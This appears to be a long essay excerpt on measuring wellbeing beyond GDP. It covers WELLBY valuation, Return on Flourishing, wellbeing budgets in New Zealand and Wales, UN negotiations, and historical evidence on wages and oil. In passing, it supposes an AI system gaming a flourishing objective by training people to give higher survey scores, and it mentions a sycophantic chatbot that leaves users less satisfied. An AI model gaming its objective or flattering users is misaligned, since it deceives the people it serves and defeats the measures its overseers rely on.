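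### Welfare in units of consumption

Economists can avoid asking people how they feel by putting a price on the main conditions of life. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality in a single figure for each country. Imagine living as a random member of another country's population, without knowing whether you will be rich or poor. The measure, λ, is the factor by which we would have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make a random life there equally good. In the simplest version,

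ln λ = ((e − e_US) ÷ e_US) × u + ln(c ÷ c_US) + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)) − ½(σ² − σ_US²)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of a person's leisure, and σ is the spread of consumption, measured as the standard deviation of its logarithm. The value of one year of life in the country is u = ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − ½σ², where ū is a constant for the value of being alive. The four terms give the contributions of longer life, consumption, leisure and equality.

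The last term follows from the logarithm, which makes welfare lower in a more unequal country with the same average consumption. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 20 per cent but also raises σ from 0.5 to 0.8. The first change adds ln 1.2, or 0.182, and the second subtracts ½(0.64 − 0.25), or 0.195, so welfare falls by about 1 per cent.

Jones and Klenow found that welfare is highly correlated with GDP per person, but that the two often differ substantially. France had 67 per cent of American income per person but 92 per cent of American welfare, because its people lived longer, worked less and were more equal. Many developing countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in GDP per person. In the 2010 version of their paper, mortality mattered most among the components they added.

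By this measure, the AI service would raise its users' welfare by about 1.7 per cent if they previously spent £30,000 a year each and now spend the extra £500 too. The measure doesn't include how harried they feel. A more serious problem for a society with advanced AI is that it counts all time outside paid work as leisure. If people lost their jobs to AI and the state replaced their wages in full, measured welfare would go up, but the evidence on involuntary unemployment suggests that many of them would be worse off.

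The measure also works better in stable times than in upheavals. Jones and Klenow explain in their appendix that it uses one year's data and assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay constant. A baby born just before AI transforms the labour market will not have the working life implied by that year's data.

### The WELLBY and its price

A WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. The AI service lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points for 5,000 people for a year, a loss of 500 WELLBYs. HM Treasury recommends valuing each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the loss is worth £6.5 million, £1.5 million more than the income gained. The service does £3 million of net harm at the top of the range and breaks even at the bottom.

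The £13,000 is the midpoint between two estimates. The lower one starts from the British government's value for a year of life in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 out of 10, and HM Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead. A year of healthy life is therefore worth 7 points, and one point is worth £10,023. There is little evidence for the rating of 1, and a small British study put the equivalent of being dead at 2, which would raise the value of a point to £11,693.

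The higher estimate comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. If life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of income, a person with average earnings of £30,673 would give up income for small improvements in life satisfaction at a rate of about £15,649 per point (£30,673 ÷ 1.96). Halving the assumed effect of income would double the value of each point.

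The value has not changed since 2021. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, refers readers to the earlier guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she pointed to the 2021 version and announced no new value.

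Officials have to convert the figure to current prices. HM Treasury multiplies it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices, and by the ratio of current to 2019 real GDP per person raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 30 per cent since 2019 and real GDP per person had not changed, a WELLBY would be worth £16,900. The 500 WELLBYs lost would then be worth £8.45 million, compared with £5 million of income in today's money.

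This calculation treats £500 as equally valuable to everyone, but £500 does more for a poor person. We can use the same coefficient of 1.96 to express the money in WELLBYs instead.

| Each user's income before the service | WELLBYs gained from the money | Net effect after losing 500 |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 956 | +456 |
| £19,350 | 500 | 0 |
| £30,673 | 317 | −183 |
| £60,000 | 163 | −337 |

The service is good for people on low incomes and bad for people on average incomes. HM Treasury has a similar correction for money, which multiplies a group's gains by the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. For users on half the median income, the £5 million would count as £12.3 million, more than the £6.5 million loss. Officials must also show the unweighted figure, and the manual warns that no single number is enough to judge value for money.

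A total in WELLBYs also doesn't show how a loss is spread across people. The total is the same whether 500 people each lose a whole point, about twice the effect of unemployment, or 5,000 people each lose a tenth of a point. Many people would think the first outcome is much worse.

### Whether answers from 0 to 10 can be added up

Adding up WELLBYs makes sense only if a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8, and if a point means the same for everyone. HM Treasury states both assumptions. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that researchers can rarely justify them.

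Bond and Lang start from the fact that survey answers only rank levels of happiness, without showing how far apart they are. Suppose everyone in Northtown answers 6, while half of Southtown answers 4 and the other half 7. Northtown is ahead on average, by 6 to 5.5. But a 7 might reflect much more happiness than a 6, so that the true amounts behind answers of 4, 6 and 7 are 4, 5 and 10. The order of the answers hasn't changed, yet Southtown is now ahead by 7 to 5. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and showed that they could reverse the standard results in each by transforming the scale in ways they considered plausible.

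Others have replied that most people don't use the scale in such a lopsided way. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that many reversals occur only if the scale is very uneven, and that some results hold however the scale is stretched, as long as the answers stay in the same order. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald later used long-running surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether the answers predict behavior. As people's satisfaction with a job, a relationship or a home fell, their likelihood of leaving it rose in a nearly straight line. That would be surprising if the steps on the scale differed wildly in size, though it doesn't prove that they are equal.

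A third reply is to compare medians, because stretching the scale does not change which person is in the middle. This can make some comparisons between groups valid, but it doesn't help with the WELLBY, which requires adding up everyone's gains and losses.

The replies are convincing enough for large effects that many studies find, such as the harm from unemployment, but less so for close calculations. If the AI service mostly upset people who were already miserable, and a point at the bottom of the scale mattered twice as much as one elsewhere, the true loss would be nearer 1,000 WELLBYs than 500. The result is therefore only a rough guide for officials who price a WELLBY at £13,000, and a £1.5 million difference between two numbers of this size is too small to support a conclusion.

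### When people get used to things

Satisfaction often recovers after a change. If the users of the AI service stopped minding the prompts after six months, the loss would be 250 WELLBYs, worth £3.25 million, and the service would pass. That result is right if they really feel better, but they may instead have changed how they use the rating scale. Someone who has slowly lost touch with friends might now rate their life 7 when they would once have rated the same life 5.

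As with the widows near Calcutta, the survey answer alone can't show which has happened. Researchers can also look at how people sleep, how much time they spend with friends and whether they leave when leaving is free. Adaptation also varies a great deal. HM Treasury reports that people do not get used to unemployment while it lasts, so the harms from AI may not all fade.

### Return on Flourishing

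Ruan and colleagues want companies and governments to judge AI projects by a measure that looks like a financial return. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Overall flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six, with weights that add up to 1. It can also give extra weight to some people, such as those who are worse off. The Return on Flourishing is

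RoF = ΔF ÷ C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing compared with what would have happened without the project, and C is the cost in money and other resources.

In the AI service example, suppose the £500 raises everyone's financial score by 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and the prompts lower the emotional score by 0.1 for half of them. With equal weights, F rises by (0.1 − 0.05) ÷ 6 per person, or 83 points in total. If the service costs £1 million, its return is 83 points per million pounds. But if the emotional dimension had more than twice the weight of the financial one, the return would be negative. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet calibrated the weights.

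A positive return is therefore only the first of five conditions for expanding a project. No important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must hold up under other reasonable weights and measures, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

The paper's main example depends largely on these safeguards. A hypothetical company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs in stages over twelve months, so that the units still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The project would be a success by the standards of an ordinary business case, but under the proposed rules the company would have to redesign it, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay.

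This deals with hidden losses better than any choice of weights, and the WELLBY has no equivalent. Ruan and colleagues criticise the WELLBY because a single satisfaction score can conceal a decline in relationships, for example. A defender could reply that people consider their relationships when they rate their lives, and give them the importance they themselves think right. Return on Flourishing instead uses thresholds that someone else sets. It calls for workers and others affected to help set them, because a company that chose its own could make almost any project pass.

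Because the measure is a ratio, it also favours small, cheap projects. An app that adds 10 points for £1,000 has ten times the return of a clinic that adds 10,000 points for £10 million, but the clinic does a thousand times as much good. A health service that funded only the projects with the best ratios might never build the clinic.

The proposal goes further and puts flourishing into the goal of AI systems themselves. Instead of maximising Π, which stands for profit, engagement or output, a system would maximise

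R = αΠ + βF

where α and β are weights. If Π is in pounds and α is 1, then β is simply the price of a point of flourishing, so somebody has to make the same kind of decision that produced the £13,000 WELLBY. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 once AI makes goods abundant. That makes flourishing the dominant goal only if α falls towards zero at the same time, or if the units happen to make F large compared with Π.

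A system that maximised R would also have a strong incentive to exploit the gaps in F, as Goodhart's law predicts. If F included workers' survey answers, a system could raise F by training people to give higher scores. Ruan and colleagues do not claim that their measure is ready to be an AI system's goal, and they have not yet tested it in a field trial. The measure is more promising as a checklist for people deciding whether to keep a system than as a target for the system.

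### Scoring an AI model's answers

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, as Ruan and colleagues describe it, scores AI models' answers on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning, character, health, financial stability and faith. Its developers tested 28 models and found them weakest on faith and spirituality, character and virtue, and meaning and purpose.

The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root. This penalises uneven performance. A model with six scores of 80 and one of 20 has an ordinary average of 71 but a geometric mean of 66. A score near zero would pull the total down to almost nothing, but the penalty is otherwise fairly mild, so a reader still needs the separate scores to notice the 20.

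The choice of dimensions matters here too. A low score for faith reduces a model's total for every user, although a religious user may want a chatbot that can discuss prayer well and an atheist may see no loss in one that can't.

Such a test is quick and cheap, and it can catch a model that gives cruel or reckless advice before anyone uses it. But it evaluates only text, and a person's wellbeing depends on what happens after they read it. They may ignore good advice to call a friend, or follow it once and then spend every evening with the chatbot. A judge who read a single warm answer from the sycophantic chatbot could easily have missed that it left users less satisfied with their real-life interactions.

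Researchers have to follow people over time to find out how AI affects their lives. Ruan and colleagues call for randomised trials in which one group doesn't use AI at all. They point out that an earlier trial comparing text and voice chatbots had no such group, so it could not show whether either kind was better than no chatbot. They also want trials to measure more than loneliness, because people can spend less time with family and have fewer people to call when ill without feeling lonelier.

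These trials need many participants. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a simple trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average fall of 0.1. In the AI service example, only half the users are affected, so the average fall is 0.05 before counting the benefit of the money. Detecting that would take about 25,000 people in each group, which is more people than use the service. Researchers could use fewer people by questioning the same ones before and after, but a small company might still never learn that its product was doing more harm than good.

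## Whether wellbeing measures change what governments do

Even a well-designed measure helps nobody unless it changes a decision. Supporters of wellbeing statistics usually assume that it will. United Nations University (2026) puts the assumption in a phrase that goes back to the Stiglitz commission, "what you measure affects what you do". For this to be true of governments, four things have to happen:

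1. Publication. Statisticians publish figures on how people's lives are going.
2. Attention. Ministers, journalists or voters take notice of the figures.
3. Decisions. The government spends money or writes rules differently as a result.
4. Outcomes. People's lives go better than they otherwise would have.

Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) argue that statistical offices can assemble the data for many indicators, and that the main challenge is getting governments to use those indicators in policy and budgets. Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, launched a national wellbeing framework in 2023. He still treated GDP growth as the sign of a healthy economy in his May 2026 budget speech, according to The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era*, and he promoted competition reforms by citing the $13 billion they could add to GDP.

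### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand tried harder than most countries to build wellbeing into its spending decisions. Labour-led governments presented five wellbeing budgets between 2019 and 2023. The governments aimed to direct new money to where it would improve wellbeing most, using a Treasury framework that covered twelve areas of life. A 2020 law required the finance minister to state wellbeing objectives before each budget and then explain how they had guided it. It also required the Treasury to report regularly on the country's wellbeing.

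Simon Upton, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment and an independent officer of parliament, examined the first three of these budgets in *Wellbeing budgets and the environment* (2021). His team read dozens of internal budget documents and found little evidence that much had changed for the environment. When Treasury officials advised against an environmental proposal, they nearly always used the traditional arguments for holding down spending. Upton saw no sign that they opposed proposals because of possible harm to wellbeing.

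One reason is that the approach applied mainly to new spending. The government budgeted NZ$147 billion for 2021/22, and most of that continued from earlier years with little scrutiny. Another is that officials left the environment out of their main analysis of current wellbeing, along with three of the other eleven areas, because the survey they relied on had no environmental data. They still set an environmental objective, but the gap in the survey narrowed their analysis, which is unwelcome support for the claim about measurement.

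Upton looked only at the environment, where benefits are often slow and hard to price. Mental health seems to offer better evidence that the wellbeing budgets changed spending, because the 2019 budget allocated NZ$1.9 billion to it. However, a government inquiry had called for major changes to mental health care only months earlier, so the government might have spent much of that money anyway. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) quotes a broader assessment by Derek Gill, who found no "appreciable practical difference" in the major budget decisions, though he noted a few exceptions among small programmes.

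A 2022 article in The Conversation defended the budgets by arguing that problems such as child poverty and poor mental health need decades of sustained effort. This is a good answer to anyone who expected better outcomes by 2022, but a weaker one to Upton and Gill, who examined budget decisions, which could have changed in the first year.

The legal duty was easy to satisfy. In 2024 a new government led by the National Party declared that its general policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives. The New Zealand Treasury considered a stricter duty that would require governments to name outcomes the public could hold them to, but it recommended repealing the existing one instead. The Treasury's own reviewers objected that it had not consulted the public.

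The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act* (2026) removed the objectives and the Treasury's wellbeing report from 1 July 2026. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued that a strong economy and better public services advance wellbeing in any case, as the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) reports. Future governments may still set wellbeing objectives. The Act also keeps a separate duty to report on child poverty with each budget.

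### A law for future generations in Wales

Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The Act requires public bodies to work towards seven wellbeing goals and consider the long term, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise and monitor them. The commissioner's *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) credits the Act with helping to bring about ambitious transport policies.

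The best-known example is a motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled it in June 2019 against a planning inspector's recommendation. The commissioner at the time had opposed the road under the Act. Drakeford gave the cost as one reason, but said he would have refused the road because of the damage to protected wetlands even if the money had been available. The Act may well have strengthened the case against the road, but Drakeford might have cancelled it for those two reasons without the Act.

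Beyond this one decision, Audit Wales found that some public bodies had used the Act well and others had given it little or no explicit consideration. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that the Act is "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", according to Audit Wales. A committee of the Welsh parliament agreed in March 2026. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that the committee found that few people know about the Act, that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, and that the Act lacks the power to hold them to account.

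Life satisfaction and anxiety among Welsh adults are getting worse, according to BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. This doesn't show that the Act failed, because both might have been worse without it. The health service's cuts to prevention funding are stronger evidence, since the Act specifically calls on public bodies to prevent problems.

### Appraisal in Britain and screening in Bhutan

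Britain's approach is more technical and relies on the Treasury's price for a WELLBY. Suppose a council can afford either a road junction that saves £3 million of travel time or a befriending scheme that raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 lonely people by 0.3 points for a year. Without a price for wellbeing, officials can count hardly any of the scheme's benefit. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the scheme's 300 WELLBYs are worth £3.9 million, so it ranks above the junction.

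The table can change a decision only if somebody acts on it. Jonas Eliasson and colleagues tested this for road projects in Norway and Sweden in 2015. In Sweden, the ratio of benefits to costs strongly affected which roads civil servants chose but only weakly affected politicians' choices. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect the choice. British ministers may behave differently, but these results suggest that the WELLBY will have most influence on choices that ministers leave to officials.

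British guidance allows officials to use the WELLBY but does not require it in every appraisal. At a UN event in July 2026, Britain said it tracks its 59 wellbeing indicators through the Treasury's appraisal manual (United Nations, 2026). This is the government's own account, and nobody appears to have published a count of the decisions that wellbeing measures changed.

Officials in Bhutan screen whole policies by scoring each draft from 1 to 4 on about two dozen criteria, such as stress, equity and water pollution, where 3 means no effect. A policy that averages less than 3 goes back for changes. By Bhutanese officials' account, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before they assessed membership with this tool, and 19 of 24 opposed it afterwards.

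This comes closer to an experiment than anything in Wales or New Zealand, because the same people voted before and after. But the account comes from officials describing their own tool. A long discussion might have changed their minds even without scores, and we can't tell whether staying out made Bhutanese people better off. In 2022, Bhutan dissolved the commission that ran the screening as part of a civil service reform.

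Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.781 in 2022. Yet by 2024 about 9 per cent of the population had moved abroad, according to the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Most were young, and many went to Australia. Wages there are several times higher, and Bhutanese schools teach in English, so people can leave a country they like to earn more. But the index can miss problems that lead people to leave, because it surveys only people who live in Bhutan. If a young graduate who can't find a job moves to Australia, she no longer lowers the index.

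### Whether the politics came first

Governments that adopt the measures may already care about wellbeing and would have made similar decisions without them, which would also fit the records above. Ortynsky, Farag and Mou (2025) interviewed 22 people from New Zealand's central government for *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*. At least 90 per cent emphasised politics, direction from inside government and the international policy environment as reasons for adopting wellbeing budgets.

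The Treasury's framework, however, dates from an earlier National government, which wanted to spend early in people's lives to save on welfare and prisons later. The parties therefore disagreed less about measuring wellbeing than about organising budgets around it. The framework helped ministers who wanted wellbeing budgets to build them, but it didn't stop later ministers from dropping them within a year.

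To separate the two explanations, we can look at what a government does with a measure it did not choose. New Zealand is the clearest case, and there the measure had no visible influence on the next government. Wales had not faced this test by the time of the committee's report, because Labour had led every Welsh government since the Act passed. The Bhutanese vote is the best evidence that a measure can change a government's decisions, since officials who were inclined to join the WTO apparently changed their minds. Overall, the measures seem to help governments that already want to improve wellbeing, but there is little sign that they persuade other governments to try.

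### Voters who respond to life satisfaction

Governments might have to care about wellbeing even without an official index, because unhappy people vote against them. George Ward compared four decades of general election results in 15 European countries with surveys of life satisfaction. He estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in national life satisfaction goes with a gain of about 8.5 percentage points in the governing parties' vote share, compared with about 4.5 points for the same rise in economic growth. Life satisfaction also explained more of the variation in election results than the usual economic indicators. But it normally changes slowly, so few governments could raise it by a full standard deviation in one term.

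In Britain, Federica Liberini, Michela Redoano and Eugenio Proto followed the same people over time and found that those satisfied with their lives were 1.6 per cent more likely to support the governing party. A 10 per cent rise in family income increased support by only 0.18 per cent. Both effects are small, but they could matter in a close election.

Ward and three co-authors found a much stronger pattern in the United States, where they averaged more than two million survey responses by county. In 2016, the less optimistic people in a county were about their future lives, the more Donald Trump improved on the results of earlier Republican candidates (a correlation of −0.78). County averages smooth out most of the differences between individuals, so one person's optimism would predict their vote much less accurately. Unhappy counties also tended to vote against the incumbent, Barack Obama,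 in 2012.

These studies can't fully rule out that people feel better because their party is in power. To address this, Liberini and her co-authors studied widowed people and found that some of them became less likely to support the government after their spouse died. This suggests that unhappiness affects votes, but it also shows that voters punish ministers for things no minister caused. Governments therefore have an incentive to improve people's lives, but it is imprecise because votes also depend on events they don't control.

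If AI doubled output and left people lonely and insecure, a government that boasted about growth could still lose the next election. But its successor might not give voters what they need, because a minister who knows only that people are unhappy doesn't know whether to fix housing, jobs or chatbots. Wellbeing data could help the minister decide.

### The negotiations at the United Nations

Governments are now deciding whether to adopt a common set of measures. The United Nations began consulting its member states in May 2026, after the expert group published its dashboard of 31 indicators. More than 160 submissions followed, and on 4 September the organisers circulated an "elements paper" that summarises the main ideas. It describes a limited set of comparable indicators that would be used alongside GDP and that each country could adapt.

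Like the expert group, the states have not agreed on a headline number. Some want none, some want a few headline measures and others want a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, which have published a roadmap towards negotiating a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched its existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators. This is progress towards publishing the figures, but it doesn't yet show that ministers will use them.

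*First Open UN Consultation on the Beyond GDP Framework* (Wandel, 2026) unofficially summarizes what states said in May. Russia wanted GDP to remain the principal indicator and rejected subjective measures. China asked for objective, quantifiable measures, and Pakistan questioned why peace and human rights should rank as foundations. Germany, Japan and Britain were more open to asking people about their lives.

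The sharpest dispute was over whether the new measures should influence who gets cheap loans and aid. Many developing countries want them to, because a country can have a fairly high income and still be very exposed to storms or debt. Canada, Australia and New Zealand opposed any such use. According to The Point, countries that wanted American aid under the Marshall Plan after the Second World War had to start recording their national product by a common standard. National accounts became important partly because money depended on them, and the same could happen to wellbeing indicators if lenders began to use them. But that would also give governments a reason to manipulate the results.

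### Gaming and excuses

Some governments already manipulate their GDP figures. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Satellites can't be used to check life satisfaction figures. Foreign pollsters can run their own surveys, but only if the government lets them in and people feel safe enough to answer honestly.

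A government could also raise the score without inventing any data. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives much lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics, and the difference was far larger than the effect of the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. A statistics office could produce a large apparent rise in wellbeing by moving a question about politics to the end of the survey. Ministers could also try to raise the score by making cash payments just before each survey, or by neglecting people whom surveys seldom reach, such as prisoners and the homeless.

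Using several measures and having an independent office publish its questions in advance both make this harder. These safeguards are easiest to keep while nobody's job depends on the result, so giving wellbeing the political weight of GDP would make them harder to keep.

Politicians can also use wellbeing initiatives to draw attention away from other problems. David Cameron launched Britain's national wellbeing programme in November 2010, a month after his government announced deep spending cuts, and critics suspected it was meant to distract from them. Venezuela created a vice-ministry of "supreme social happiness" in 2013, shortly before its economy collapsed. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for happiness in 2016, although it bans political parties and jails critics.

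This is a reason to keep political rights out of any average, but not a reason to prefer GDP, since rulers have long used growth as an excuse in the same way. If an index combines free elections with housing and health, a government that improves its hospitals enough can abolish elections and still raise its score.

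## Historical evidence on institutions that spread or concentrate gains

The effects of wellbeing measures are hard to identify in countries whose governments already cared about wellbeing. Historians and economists have the same difficulty with larger choices, such as who may vote or who owns a country's oil. To show that such a choice changed a society's course, they need places that started out alike, chose differently and then stayed different for a long time.

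The division of Korea is close to a natural experiment. In August 1945 two American officers hurriedly chose the 38th parallel as a dividing line, using a small map. Both halves had the same language and the same history of Japanese rule, and the North had more of the heavy industry. Today the average income in the South is more than twenty times that in the North. Almost everyone attributes the gap to the two political and economic systems, but the comparison can't show which differences between the systems mattered most, because ownership, alliances and rulers all differed at once.

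Most comparisons give weaker evidence about causes. A country may have become democratic because it grew rich, rather than the reverse, or something else, such as good schools, may have caused both. Researchers who study only successful countries can't tell whether unsuccessful ones made the same choices. A data set may also leave out countries that no longer exist, and including them might change the result.

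### British wages during the Industrial Revolution

British workers seem to have waited a long time to share in the gains from the first factories. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. By his figures, capital's share of national income grew from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half.

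Allen's explanation does not depend on a change in institutions. New technology made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20. Owners invested part of their profits. By the middle of the century they had built as many machines, railways and factories as the new technology required, and wages then grew along with output.

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) pay more attention to what the machines did and who had power. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created demand for handloom weaving, which was easy to learn and paid well. Power looms then replaced the weavers, and this time no other industry was growing fast enough to hire them. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old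 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. That year there were still about 240,000 handloom weavers, while factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving.

Workers had little political power in either period. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The spinners fared better because their machines created work for people elsewhere, so institutions can't explain the whole difference.

According to Acemoglu and Johnson, gains became more widely shared, mostly after 1850, for two reasons. Railways, heavy industry and modern factories created new tasks, such as design, repair and clerical work. Wider voting rights and stronger unions helped workers claim part of what they produced.

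The dates fit the first change better than the second. By Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, then grew by 0.86 per cent a year until 1860. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Political rights therefore probably didn't start the rise in wages, but they may help to explain why wages grew faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900.

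Historians also disagree about how far wages lagged. The 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's index, while Gregory Clark uses different data on wages and prices. *Unreal wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, uses the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year a day-labourer worked. Crafts (2020) compares the results in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

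| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, newer estimate | 38% |

If Clark is right, wages did not lag at all. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates, but even with the lower ones he finds that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 per cent.

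Labour's share of income could hold up while real wages lagged behind output because the prices of Britain's exports fell much faster than the prices of the things workers bought. Suppose a worker makes 100 yards of cloth a week, which sell for £2, and gets half the money. A better machine doubles his output, but the price of cloth halves. He still gets £1 out of £2, so he can't buy any more bread even though he makes twice as much cloth. His employer's share hasn't grown, because the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad. Crafts does find that profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

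People still draw opposite lessons from this history. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) credits labour laws, public education and social insurance with spreading the gains. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best. That is fair for the workforce as a whole, but the weavers' pay undoubtedly collapsed.

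### Oil and autocracy

Oil is the nearest precedent for an economy that can produce a lot of income with few workers, so the argument about an "intelligence curse" borrows from it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, controlling for each country's income, earlier political system and the size of its Muslim population, among other things. He estimated that a country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would score 1.5 points lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale than it would without oil. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring governments less money, had no such effect.

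Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect. One is that people who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends it. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent when he accounted for how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, by 7 per cent when he accounted for government spending, and by 6 per cent when he accounted for military budgets. These results fit the theory but leave most of the effect unexplained.

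Saudi Arabia might well be an autocracy even without oil, and comparing it with Sweden can't rule that out. A better test compares each country with itself as its oil income changes. Ross reported in a footnote that his result for oil was no longer statistically significant when he made this comparison. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo ran a similar test with data going back to 1800 in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that oil or minerals kept autocracies in place.

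Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and the money began to go to the state. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

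Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted their case histories. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, 45 had become more democratic or shown no harm, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a resource curse. But most of the world was becoming more democratic, and countries without oil had moved further toward democracy.

Reverse causation is another worry, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because no other industry can survive there. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, replies that companies explore and drill less in autocracies and war zones, which would make a curse harder to detect. He also cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

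The most awkward objection concerns which countries are in the data. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil affected which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became independent states. If a small monarchy with oil became a country while a neighbour absorbed a small monarchy without oil, the data will include the oil-rich autocracy but not the oil-poor one it should be compared with. When they correct for this, they find that oil has a negligible effect on the survival of autocracies. Ross's 2001 study partly supports this objection. When he allowed for the peninsula's seven states differing from other countries in ways besides oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained significant.

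The evidence suggests that oil has done some harm to democracy since about 1980, but a few Gulf monarchies may account for much of this effect. Oil has also made many people better off. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. The discoveries raised GDP per person and education levels and reduced infant mortality, but they weakened democratic institutions. A government that measured only living standards would have missed the harm to democracy.

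### Norway, Botswana and the order of events

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, and it had strong unions and a capable civil service by the time it found its first big oil field in 1969. In 1990 its parliament created a fund to invest the state's oil income, and the government now aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year on average. Ross noted in 2001 that large oil discoveries appeared not to harm democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

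Norway alone is weak evidence, because people cite it for having turned out well. It was also already fairly rich, which may have mattered more than its institutions. Botswana is a useful second case, and *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) lists both countries among the more successful resource-rich economies. Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, and it held elections before its diamond mines opened. By 1995 its mineral exports equalled 35 per cent of GDP, the highest figure on Ross's list. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and handed over power.

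Venezuela, by contrast, had been a democracy for forty years, with plenty of oil, before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled the checks on their power. To avoid relying on selected cases, Wiens, Poast and Clark used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 in *The Political Resource Curse*. They found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Democracy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but countries seem much safer if they are democratic before the resource money arrives.

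### Whether democracy makes countries richer

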